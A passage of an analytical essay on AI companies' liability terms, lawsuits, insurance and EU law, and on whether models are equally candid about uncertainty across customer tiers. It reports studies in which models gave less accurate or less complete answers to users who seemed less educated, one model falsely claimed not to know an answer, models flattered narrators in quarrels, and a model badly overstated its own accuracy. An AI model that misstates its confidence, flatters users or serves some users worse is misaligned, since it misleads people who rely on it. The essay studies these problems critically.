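| Anthropic | $100 | $120 | $30 | $1 million |
| Microsoft | $10 | $20 | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

Microsoft's general agreement for consumer services limits damages to one month's fee, or $10 if the service is free (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's summary of the September 2026 revision lists no change to that limit (Microsoft, 2026). The May 2024 version of Google's general terms for American users limits damages to $200 or a year's fees, whichever is greater.

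The large business can recover far more than anyone else, but only because it has paid more. A small developer can recover less than a consumer who has paid nothing, because only the consumer terms have a minimum. OpenAI and Anthropic also generally exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, for both businesses and consumers. If a bank's chatbot misquoted the bank's fees and customers left, much of the bank's loss would probably fall under that exclusion.

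OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement gave companies two protections that its consumer terms lack. OpenAI promised that its services would work largely as documented, and it lifted the limit on damages for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. So if OpenAI documented a setting that made a model abstain below 75% confidence, and the setting didn't work, a business would have grounds to complain under its contract. A hospital with enough bargaining power might even negotiate a maximum error rate. Businesses would then be paying for caution, as Xing predicted, but the standard terms don't promise it.

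### Copilot "for entertainment purposes only"

Microsoft has the bluntest consumer disclaimer. In the Copilot terms that took effect in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) says the product is "for entertainment purposes only" and tells people not to rely on it for important advice. The terms don't apply to the workplace product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, unless a particular app or service adopts them.

The wording drew attention in April 2026. Windows Latest's *Microsoft denies Copilot is only for entertainment purpose* (2026) reports that Microsoft responded by saying Copilot was for all use cases. ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* reports that Microsoft also confirmed the wording needed updating, and traces similar wording back to 2023.

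This is a documented difference between what Microsoft promises consumers and what it promises businesses. It isn't evidence that the consumer model presents guesses as facts more often, because a company can add a disclaimer without changing the model. Microsoft doesn't promise businesses much either. Its *For Online Services* warns them that the company's services aren't designed for uses where an error could kill or seriously injure someone, and aren't a substitute for professional medical judgement.

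### Protection for copyright but not for errors

OpenAI and Anthropic indemnify business customers against claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property, which means they promise to cover the customer's legal costs and damages. Microsoft makes a similar commitment for copyright. Mondaq's *Anthropic joins the party, offers copyright shield to enterprise AI customers* reports that Google and IBM also offer such protection, and that it generally doesn't extend to free versions.

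None of these promises covers a false answer. Suppose a hospital uses a model to write a leaflet about antibiotics. The AI company may have to pay for the hospital's defence if a publisher sues because the leaflet reproduces a passage from a textbook, but the hospital would have to cover any claims itself if the leaflet gives ten times the right dose.

One likely reason AI companies cover copyright claims but not errors is that they chose the training data, whereas the harm from an error depends on what the customer does with the answer. Copyright protection also has conditions, and a business loses Microsoft's if it disables the product's content filters or other safety systems. An AI company could similarly offer to cover errors if the business kept a grounding check switched on. The AI company would then have a financial reason to find out which settings prevent errors.

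Some indemnities currently require the customer to cover the vendor's costs instead. A hospital that uses Microsoft's online services where an error could injure someone must cover Microsoft's costs if a patient sues, even if the patient claims that Microsoft designed the service negligently. This obligation has no limit. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), which runs to mid-November, lists no change to this clause.

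Some consumers must also indemnify the AI company. Anthropic and Microsoft require individuals to cover claims that arise from their use of Claude or Copilot, while OpenAI requires this only of businesses and other organisations. An AI company is unlikely to pursue a patient for its legal costs, and would recover little if it did. A hospital's indemnity is worth much more because the hospital has money and insurance.

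### The airline that had to honour its chatbot's answer

A business that offers a chatbot to the public may be legally responsible for what the chatbot tells people. The best-known example is Moffatt v. Air Canada, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

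Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which applies when a business owes someone a duty of care, tells them something untrue without taking reasonable care, and they lose money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, rejected the argument, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

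The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another. A business may therefore be liable for a wrong answer even if the customer could have checked it.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot may not have used a language model, since Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. But a business in the same position today would struggle to recover its loss from an AI company, because standard contracts make the business responsible for accuracy. That gives the business a good reason to buy a grounding check, which could catch this kind of error.

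### People who never accepted the terms

False answers can also harm people who weren't using the product. In May 2023, journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights. It replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. Walters had nothing to do with the case, and he sued OpenAI for defamation.

A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 for several reasons:

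- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Riehl soon established that the claim was false.
- Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that it met the higher standard of fault that applied to him as a public figure.
- Walters had suffered no actual loss, and couldn't recover other damages either.

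The first reason matters most for honesty about uncertainty. Both OpenAI's general disclaimer and ChatGPT's statements to Riehl about its own limits during the conversation helped OpenAI's defence. That defence would have been weaker if the model had been trained to leave out such statements.

Later plaintiffs may have stronger cases. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over a false claim in Google's AI-written search summaries that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result. Unlike Walters, it claims actual losses, and it has a better argument that it isn't a public figure. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google later that year over its models' false claims about him. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether Google was liable in either case.

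Wolf River's loss was commercial, although the errors appeared in a free consumer product. Google can't rely on a $200 liability limit against a company that is suing over what other people read. Such liability gives AI companies a reason to make their models cautious about named people and businesses in every customer tier, especially in the free products that reach the most readers.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

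State governments pose the largest legal threat to OpenAI's consumer business. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported that month. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't. They say ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different ages and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. The lawsuits are pending.

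Consumer protection law lets a state sue a company over how it presented its product. The state acts for the public, so a $100 limit on liability to each user and an agreement to settle disputes in private arbitration generally don't stop it. The state may also seek a penalty for each violation, and these penalties add up quickly for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

An injured person can also sue under product liability law, arguing that the product's design was defective. Megan Garcia brought such a claim against Character.AI, which runs a chat app with fictional characters, after her teenage son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the claim proceed over the app's design but not over the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

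If other courts adopt the judge's distinction between content and design, it could help people harmed by overconfident answers. One answer that gives a wrong dose looks like content, but a model's general tendency to state guesses as facts looks more like design, particularly if the company could have changed it with a line in a system prompt. No court has yet ruled on that argument, and a plaintiff would still have to prove that the missing warning caused the harm.

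These cases are mostly about safety, and only some of the allegations involve false statements. The cases could therefore push OpenAI towards refusing medical questions instead of admitting doubt about its answers.

### A hospital tool's claimed error rate

States can also protect business customers from false claims about accuracy. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold several Texas hospitals a tool that summarises patients' conditions for their doctors. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals.

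The case ended in a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to tell customers about known risks and to either explain how it calculates any such figures or have an independent auditor check them. The terms last five years.

A rate that low is very hard to verify. A company that examined 300,000 summaries and found no severe hallucinations could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. If it examined only 3,000 and found none, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. Someone also has to decide which errors count as severe.

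The settlement gives companies a reason to be honest about a product's error rate, but not necessarily to make the product express doubt. If Pieces had properly measured and advertised an error rate of 5%, the advertisement would have been true even if its tool stated every error with complete confidence. This kind of protection helps businesses more than consumers, because businesses are more likely to ask for an error rate before buying, and consumer apps rarely advertise one.

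### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 will give people in the EU a stronger claim against the makers of defective software. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Under its strict liability rule, an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

The directive explicitly counts software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems and cloud-based software. It compensates people, not companies, and compensation also depends on the kind of loss.

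| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| A patient's injury after following a chat app's advice | Yes |
| A patient's injury after a doctor followed a hospital tool's advice | Yes |
| Destruction of someone's private files | Yes |
| Damage to a machine used only for work | No |
| Money that an investor loses because of a false answer | No |
| A company's lost profits | No |

Each "yes" assumes that the product was defective. The last three losses might still lead to a claim under other laws.

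The directive therefore encourages caution wherever people could get hurt, not only in consumer products. A hospital tool can injure a patient as badly as a free app can. If a third party contributed to the harm, such as a doctor who failed to check the dose, that doesn't reduce the maker's liability. Fault on the part of the injured person can reduce it, so an app's maker might argue that a patient ignored a warning.

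An AI company can't use its terms to limit what it owes an injured person under the directive, but it can ask a business customer to reimburse it. Microsoft's indemnity for risky uses expressly covers claims based on strict liability. If that clause holds up in a European court, a hospital could end up paying for an error in a hospital tool, while Microsoft would pay for an error in its own consumer app. An AI company with such contracts would have more reason to worry about errors in its consumer app than in its business tools.

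It is much less clear whether a wrong answer makes a chatbot defective. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the previous directive that wrong advice didn't make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. A column in the paper had recommended applying grated horseradish to sore joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction.

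An AI company could argue that a wrong dose is information, like the newspaper column. A patient could reply that the newspaper only carried the advice, whereas the software produced the dose, and that software which states guesses as facts isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect. The patient's argument is reasonable, since the directive names AI systems, but European courts will have to settle the matter. Until they do, an AI company can't be sure whether it will have to pay for wrong answers.

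### Insurance for AI errors

A business that can't recover its losses from an AI company might turn to its insurer, but insurers have become wary of covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against directors. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time.

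Insurers are used to handling mistakes made by one hospital at a time. A faulty model could cause the same dosing error in a thousand hospitals in a week, and a single insurer might have to pay all the claims.

Other insurers sell cover for the same risk. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling a policy backed by Lloyd's of London that covers damages and legal costs when an AI product performs worse than expected. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018.

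Such a policy wouldn't necessarily cover the ordinary errors of a chatbot that was 85% accurate when the business bought it. But the insurer has to know how accurate the product was initially, so the business has to get it tested. An insurer could also charge less for a product that abstains when it is unsure, which would give the business a financial reason to choose a higher threshold. This supports Xing's prediction better than the standard contracts do.

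Nobody offers an equivalent discount to someone who uses a free app. AI companies' own insurance could have a similar effect if insurers demanded evidence about how a consumer product handles uncertainty, but enough cover for a consumer product is hard to find. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Either amount is small compared with the possible cost of claims from ChatGPT's users.

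### Whether a disclaimer protects a model that sounds sure

OpenAI and its competitors tell users in their terms not to trust an answer without checking it. If a company trained its model to sound sure because users rated such answers higher, the company would be encouraging the trust it warns users against.

A disclaimer works best in a contract dispute with a business. Courts usually assume that companies can understand the contracts they sign, and a hospital that agreed to check every dose would find it hard to complain that it had relied on a wrong one. Consumers have more protection. EU law treats a term that excludes liability for a consumer's death or injury as potentially unfair, and under the new directive, a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission judges a company's claims by their overall impression, and fine print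 may not be enough to correct a misleading one. Microsoft would have trouble arguing that a confident medical answer was meant as entertainment after saying that Copilot was for all uses.

A company's liability also depends on its intent. California law, which governs OpenAI's consumer terms and many of Anthropic's business contracts, doesn't let anyone use a contract to escape responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. In 2025 the state's supreme court confirmed, in New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products, that this also rules out limits on damages for wilful injury. A company that knowingly trained a model to present uncertain drug doses as certain might therefore lose the protection of its $100 limit.

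Proving this would be difficult, because training on users' ratings can make a model overconfident without anyone intending it. A plaintiff would probably need internal documents showing that the company had measured the problem, knew it was dangerous and went ahead. This gives companies a perverse incentive not to measure their models' calibration, because then they would have no such documents. But not measuring it is also risky, since a court might decide that a careful company would have tested a product that millions of people ask about their health.

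The easiest response is to add "check with your doctor" to every medical answer. That might reduce a company's liability, but a specific statement such as "I couldn't find a dose for patients whose kidneys have just failed" would help patients more, and would probably help the company in court too. OpenAI won against Walters partly because of ChatGPT's statement that it couldn't open a link. A company that removed such statements from its consumer app to please users would lose some of its best evidence if it were sued.

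## When a difference between customers is dishonest

A company can make its consumer app less candid than its business product without breaking the law or its own published rules. Whether that is dishonest depends on how the products differ.

Suppose a company offers a free app to the public and sells a tool to pharmacists, and users of both ask whether two medicines are safe to take together. Both products use the same well-calibrated model, which is 70% confident that the medicines are safe together unless the table gives another figure.

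| What differs | Pharmacists' tool | Free app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The threshold, which both products disclose | "I'm not sure enough to answer" | "Probably, but I could be wrong" |
| An instruction to drop "I think" | "I think they're safe" | "They're safe" |
| Knowledge, and the app admits it | "They're safe" (95% confident) | "I think so, but I'm really not sure" (55% confident) |
| Knowledge, and the app doesn't admit it | "They're safe" (right 95% of the time) | "They're safe" (right 55% of the time) |
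| Access to a confidence score | "They're safe (70% confident)" | "They're safe" |
| A pharmacist's request for blunt best guesses | "They're safe" | "I think they're safe" |

### Thresholds and candour

If the tool's threshold is 0.9 and the app's is 0.5, only the app answers, but neither product misleads anyone. The difference may even be sensible, because a pharmacist can look up the answer in a minute and someone at home may not be able to. But the tool has to be accurate about why it didn't answer. "I have no information about these medicines" would be false, because the model has a fairly good guess.

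Disclosing the threshold matters most when a product doesn't hedge its answers. In the earlier example of a calibrated model and 100 questions, 63% of the displayed answers were right at a threshold of 0, and 90% at 0.75. People who know which threshold applies can allow for this, but those who don't will probably trust an unhedged answer equally at either threshold. An undisclosed difference in thresholds can therefore mislead people even if each threshold suits its users.

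Telling the app to drop "I think" changes only what the reader learns about the model's confidence; the threshold stays the same. In the experiments on wording, a mild hedge cut people's reliance on an answer from 96% to 64%. If those rates apply here, and 100 people each ask about a different pair of medicines, removing the hedge would lead about 22 more people to act on a right answer and 10 more to act on a wrong one.

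The instruction is dishonest even when the results are good, because the company makes this trade for its users by hiding the information they need to decide for themselves. The company might argue that the trade is a good one, which would be true if a wrong answer did less than 2.3 times as much harm as a right one did good.

The pharmacist who asks for blunt best guesses gets the same unhedged sentence as the app's users, but isn't misled, because the pharmacist knows it may be a guess. A business customer's consent doesn't cover other people who read the answers. If the pharmacist pastes the answer into a patient's notes, a nurse who reads it there won't know about the request. If a manager turns on blunt answers for the whole pharmacy, the staff need to know.

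### A cheap model that doesn't know its limits

A cheap model with less knowledge isn't dishonest if its answers make that limit clear. Its users get worse answers, but they can tell that they need to check them. A cheap model whose answers are worded as confidently as a better model's is a harder case, because it may have no internal signs of uncertainty for the company to reveal.

Models' estimates of their own accuracy can be badly wrong. After the sketch test described earlier, Gemini estimated that it had got 14.4 of 20 right, when it had averaged less than one. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that newer models also had miscalibrated confidence when they judged which answer about happiness a seventeen-year-old had written, though the study used only three texts.

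*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes honesty from truthfulness, which people often confuse. An AI system is honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if what it states is always or nearly always true. If Gemini's estimate matched its internal confidence, it was honest about that confidence but badly wrong.

Evans and colleagues argue that honesty alone is too weak a standard, because a company that benefits from a false statement could meet it with a system that believes the falsehood. Similarly, a company that only had to report its cheap model's own confidence would have little reason to improve that model's calibration.

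"Truthful AI" proposes that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true can still count as one if it suggests much more confidence than it deserves. Noting uncertainty or declining to answer makes any error much less serious.

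Whether a false statement is negligent depends on what contemporary AI can do, not on what the system that made it can do. Otherwise, companies could escape blame by using weak systems. For example, suppose an AI system that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind. The claim is negligent if nearly all other hat-selling systems would have said something more accurate, and "I don't know" counts as more accurate.

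On this test, a confident error in the free app isn't excused just because its model was too weak to detect the doubt. But the result depends on which systems count as similar. If evaluators compare free chatbots only with each other, and all of them present guesses as fact, none looks negligent. Evans and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that evaluators could build their own system for comparison, limiting its resources to keep the comparison fair. A free model then wouldn't necessarily have to match the best paid one.

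### A confidence score that only subscribers see

Suppose the company computes a confidence score for every answer but shows it only to paying customers so that more people will upgrade. It can't justify withholding the score from free users by saying that estimating confidence costs too much, because it already pays for the estimate.

Whether hiding the confidence score from free users is dishonest depends on what they see instead. If they see "I think so, but check with a pharmacist" while subscribers see "70%", both groups know the answer is uncertain, and subscribers are paying for a more precise estimate. If free users see only "They're safe", they have to pay to find out that the answer is uncertain.

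Evans and colleagues' standard almost never requires an AI system to volunteer information, so keeping the score private wouldn't violate it, but the flat answer might. In judging negligence, they would consider all the information the system could easily access and anything its developer should reasonably have given it. So a score that the company computed but withheld from the model that writes the answer would count against the company.

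This also differs from the damaged goods that economists describe. Someone who bought IBM's slower printer could see that it was slow, but a user of the free app can't see that a warning is missing.

However, the user can question the system about its earlier statement, for example by asking whether a knowledgeable third party would find it misleading. Evans and colleagues call this "truthfulness amplification". If the free app replies to "How sure are you?" with "About 70%", the company has made the information inconvenient to get but hasn't withheld it from anyone. If the app replies "Very sure", that answer is a lie on any definition. Being able to ask is a useful safeguard, but it is a poor substitute for a warning because people who don't suspect a problem won't ask.

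### The argument for a single standard

Evans and colleagues don't discuss customer tiers, but their idea supports an argument that AI companies should be equally truthful about confidence to everyone:

1. People decide how far to rely on an answer partly by how sure it sounds.
2. A company can find out, at reasonable cost, when its product sounds surer than it should.
3. A company that could prevent such overconfidence at reasonable cost, and doesn't, wrongs the people it misleads.
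4. The price a customer pays doesn't change how likely an answer is to be false, or how sure it sounds.
5. So a company should meet the same standard of truthfulness about confidence at every price.

The experiments described earlier support the first premise well. The second is true of a product's average behaviour, because a company can ask its own model thousands of questions and check the answers. It is less true of individual answers, since filters and prompts work unevenly. The third is a moral claim, and people who think buyers should look after themselves will reject it.

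The fourth premise is open to doubt, because price can change how people read a sentence. If everyone knew that free chatbots guess, people would take "They're safe" from a free chatbot to mean little more than "They're probably safe". Evans and colleagues argue similarly that the falsehoods of GPT-3, an early language model, did little harm partly because it was wrong often enough that most people knew not to trust it. But people in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues overestimated how accurate models were, and free models are now good enough that people sometimes trust them when they shouldn't.

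The conclusion should also be corrected, because the premises support a minimum standard for every product rather than "the same standard". A company could meet the same standard by removing the hedges from its pharmacists' tool, which would make the products equal but help nobody. With a minimum standard, a company could still sell exact percentages, stricter thresholds or better knowledge above that minimum.

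### Stakes, choice and cheap services

Differences in stakes are a reason to vary warnings by question, as OpenAI's rule on expressing uncertainty does, rather than by price. Evans and colleagues agree that the acceptable risk of a falsehood varies, and suggest that people may want stricter standards for legal information than for television recommendations. They also warn that caveats on everything could become as easy to ignore as terms of service. But price is a poor guide to the stakes, because a question about two medicines is as serious in a free app as in a pharmacy.

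Another reply is that adults may choose what they like, including an app that never hedges. This is sometimes right, as with the pharmacist who asked for blunt guesses. Evans and colleagues take a similar view of fiction. They don't consider a story deceptive if the system first says that it is a story, though saying so doesn't excuse a falsehood a week later. But someone who picks the free plan because it is free hasn't chosen to go without hedges, unless the company has told them that the paid plan shows doubts and the free one hides them. To respect users' choice, a company could show doubts by default and let any user turn them off.

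The most persuasive reply is that a cheap, imperfect service may be better than none. Evans and colleagues accept that high standards would raise costs and could make some uses of AI too expensive. They would normally set the standard low enough to avoid this and raise it as the technology improves. But where falsehoods would do especially serious harm, they would rather see no AI product than one that can't meet a minimum standard.

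This reply justifies offering a model that knows less, but it justifies concealing that fact only if disclosing it would make the service unaffordable. Some kinds of disclosure cost almost nothing. Even if marking each doubtful answer is too expensive, a company could state that its free model gets about one in five questions about medicines wrong. Users still wouldn't know which answers to distrust, but the notice would correct their general impression of the model's reliability.

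### Whether those least able to check get the least warning

A double standard seems especially unfair if it gives the least warning to people who can't check an answer. A pharmacist has reference books, colleagues and training that many users of a free app lack. The groups overlap, but a typical business user can check an answer more easily than a typical consumer.

Suppose that acting on a wrong answer about medicines does 10 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The threshold formula then gives 10/11, or 0.91. If pharmacists catch 80% of the errors before anyone takes a pill, the expected harm falls to twice the good, and the threshold for pharmacists falls to 2/3, or 0.67. On these figures, the public should get the more cautious product, which is the opposite of what Xing expects.

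But someone with no pharmacist to ask may also lose more when the app declines to answer. If that loss is 5 on the same scale, the best threshold is (10 − 5)/11, or 0.45. So fairness doesn't settle which group should have the higher threshold. It is clearer that the app should say when an answer is doubtful, whatever the threshold, because people who can't check the answer have no other way to find out.

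Warnings alone won't protect everyone equally, because a person has to understand a warning and be able to act on it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) had English, German and Chinese speakers rate the accuracy of statements before and after reading a model's response. Most of the ways models objected to a false statement didn't reliably convey that it was inaccurate, possibly because the objections were worded indirectly or mixed with agreement. For someone who can't look up how two medicines interact, "Ask a pharmacist before taking these together" is more useful than a hedge like "I think".

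Falsehoods are also harder to catch when a product is less truthful to people who know less. Evans and colleagues point out that a system could lie to those who know least about a subject and tell experts the truth, so that nobody who could expose the falsehoods would see them. Pharmacists who see only the careful version, for example, can't warn anyone about the version other customers get.

### Models that answer some users worse

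No study so far shows that companies give poorer customers fewer warnings. The closest evidence concerns users' education and command of English. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on multiple-choice questions, 817 that invite common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. They asked each question both on its own and after a short biography written in the user's voice. One biography described a neuroscientist from Boston, and another a villager from Russia with little schooling and imperfect English. They ran each test four times.

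On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. Accuracy fell most for users who were both. The researchers then tried to isolate the effect of education by writing pairs of biographies with similar language and the same hobbies. The table shows the share of science questions that each model got right.

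| | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3-8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

The results vary a lot by model. Claude did far worse for the less educated Iranian user, while GPT-4 showed no significant difference. Llama did worse with every biography, but better for the less educated American than for the more educated one.

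Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from declining to answer, which the researchers did not count as correct. In the main experiments, Claude declined 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In a longer version of the paper, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) quote a reply in which Claude told a villager that it "would not want to guess and possibly mislead you", although it answered the same question correctly for other users. The reply was a false "I don't know", which misstates the model's confidence just as bluffing does.

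The biographies were caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge, and people rarely introduce themselves this way. In some replies, Claude seems to have written as the user instead of replying to them, for example by mentioning "my village", so part of the effect may be imitation. All three models are also out of date. Above all, the study varied who the user seemed to be, not what the user paid, so it isn't evidence of a double standard between customer tiers.

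Newer studies find smaller gaps in accuracy. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.5 reword medical exam questions in the style of different users and gave them to GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini got 82.4% right in simple, slightly vague language and 82.9% in educated language, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It scored significantly higher than with the simple version only on a version with added instructions to reason step by step, at 83.4%. The older study used different questions and a different kind of cue, so the contrast doesn't prove that models have improved.

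Omissions in AI models' answers may now matter more than errors. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people get the same medical information however they phrase a question. They turned 60 low-risk health questions into 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese, and gave them to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the wording suggested that the user knew little about health, the answers left out more key information and gave fewer concrete next steps. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

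The missing material included limits on when something is safe, so these users got less of one important kind of warning. Hedging doesn't explain the difference, since the models gave almost no disclaimers to anyone. A prompt that told models to keep the medical content the same for every user modestly reduced the problem for most of them.

How a model learns about the user also matters. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two small open models on sensitive subjects such as race and religion. The models refused more often when told that the user was Black, but almost never refused when the request was phrased in African American or Singaporean English. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) found that 34 open models gave somewhat worse help with writing tasks when the request was in less fluent English. Response quality, scored out of five, rose by 0.04 to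 0.14 points for each one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency on a four-point scale.

None of these studies measured whether models sound more confident than they should to less educated users. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that models might express doubt differently depending on whom they seem to be addressing. It gave models identical questions but changed the relationship between speaker and listener. The models almost always expressed uncertainty when a citizen was addressing a monarch. The match between their stated confidence and their accuracy also varied greatly between relationships.

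A company could therefore treat some users worse without intending to. Evans and colleagues' standard would still cover any false statements that resulted, because it applies regardless of why a system made them. It wouldn't cover the less complete medical answers, because what they did say was accurate. Giving everyone the same warnings would require another rule about what an answer must include.

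## What users, testers and regulators can see

A promise to be equally honest with everyone is of little use if nobody can check it. Users check single answers, businesses check the tools they buy, and researchers and regulators check the companies. All of these checks would be harder if a company showed uncertainty in one product's answers and hid it in another's.

### Users who check only the doubtful answers

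In the earlier example, a calibrated model answers 100 questions and gets 37 wrong. If the app marks the 40 least certain answers as guesses, 26 of those are wrong. Suppose a user looks up the marked answers, catches every error among them, and trusts the rest. The table shows what happens if the app drops some or all of the marks.

| Answers the app marks | Answers the user checks | Errors caught | Errors missed |
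| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 40 least certain | Those 40 | 26 | 11 |
| The 20 least certain | Those 20 | 15 | 22 |
| None | 40 picked at random | About 15 | About 22 |
| None | None | 0 | 37 |

The second row shows what might happen if a company removed half of its caveats because it considered them unnecessary. The user makes 20 fewer checks and misses 11 more errors. In the third row, the user does as much checking as in the first but misses twice as many errors, because more of the checking goes to answers that are correct.

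Using a business product can also lead people to trust a consumer one too much. A nurse whose hospital tool marks its guesses will learn that unmarked answers are fairly safe, since 49 of the 60 are right. That lesson is misleading when the nurse goes home and uses a chat app that marks nothing, because its unmarked answers look the same but only 63 of 100 are right.

### Businesses that test before they buy

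A business can measure how often a tool abstains, but the result may become outdated when the supplier changes the model, the system prompt or a filter. The API gives developers some protection. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists the exact names of the models tested, including "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05" and "gpt-5.3-chat-latest". A dated name refers to one version, whereas OpenAI can switch a name ending in "latest" to a newer version. App users generally get the current version.

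Retesting helps, but small changes are hard to detect. Suppose a hospital asks 300 questions before buying a tool, and the tool abstains on 60. Six months later the hospital asks 300 new questions, and the tool abstains on 45. The fall from 20% to 15% could plausibly be chance. With 1,000 questions each time, the same fall would be unlikely to be chance. Reusing the same questions would also make a change easier to detect.

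### The same questions in the app and through the API

The public uses the app, but outside testers mostly use the API, because a program can send it thousands of questions. To measure how much this difference matters, Wang and colleagues at Stanford put identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the app and the API, within seconds of each other, between March and May 2026. They turned off memory and, where they could, web search, and asked every question five times.

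All seven systems they tested scored lower in the app, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The gap varied a lot between tests.

| Test | API | App |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science exam questions | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% |
| Expert factual questions (AA-Omniscience) | 49.9% | 46.0% |
| Sentences with a missing word | 93.8% | 88.5% |
| Quarrels told from both sides | 79.1% | 67.2% |

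The last test measures sycophancy. The model reads two accounts of a quarrel, one with the roles reversed, and fails if it sides with the narrator both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of these pairs through the API and 44.2% in the app. GPT-5.3 Instant did slightly better in the app, though that difference could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues' results are good evidence that API scores don't reliably describe the app, but weak evidence of a double standard. Their scoring leaves out replies that decline to answer, so a gap in accuracy doesn't show which product declines more often. They also couldn't confirm that each app ran the same version of the model as the API. Their ChatGPT accounts were on the Enterprise plan, so the ChatGPT app they tested was a business product.

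Testers can't easily rebuild the app through the API either. Wang and colleagues added system prompts that people had circulated as the companies' own. On the quarrels, this cut the score of Gemini 3 Flash in its fast mode from 85.8% to 55.9%, well below the app's 66.8%. It raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 79.2% to 88.0%, further from the app's 68.1%. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date.

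Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, come closer to measuring candour. They asked OpenAI's models 50 patients' questions three times each and counted the responses that contained "I can't" or "I cannot".

| Model | API | ChatGPT | ChatGPT Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 10.0% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 42.0% | 24.7% | Not tested |

Of all the published comparisons, this one best fits the predicted split, since the consumer products mentioned their limits less often. But such mentions are a poor measure of uncertainty, because they include "I can't examine you", which is true of every chatbot, but not "I'm not sure". Pu and colleagues also left the API's system prompt empty, whereas a clinic building an app would write one.

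Other differences reversed between the two models. In ChatGPT, 76% of GPT-5.3's responses included a request for more information from the patient, compared with 54% through the API. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 52% and 77%. The medical content varied much less than the style.

ChatGPT Health also failed to activate for eight of the 50 questions, and all eight concerned someone other than the user. A person asking about a relative's antibiotics might therefore get ordinary ChatGPT, and a tester who didn't notice would attribute the answer to the wrong product.

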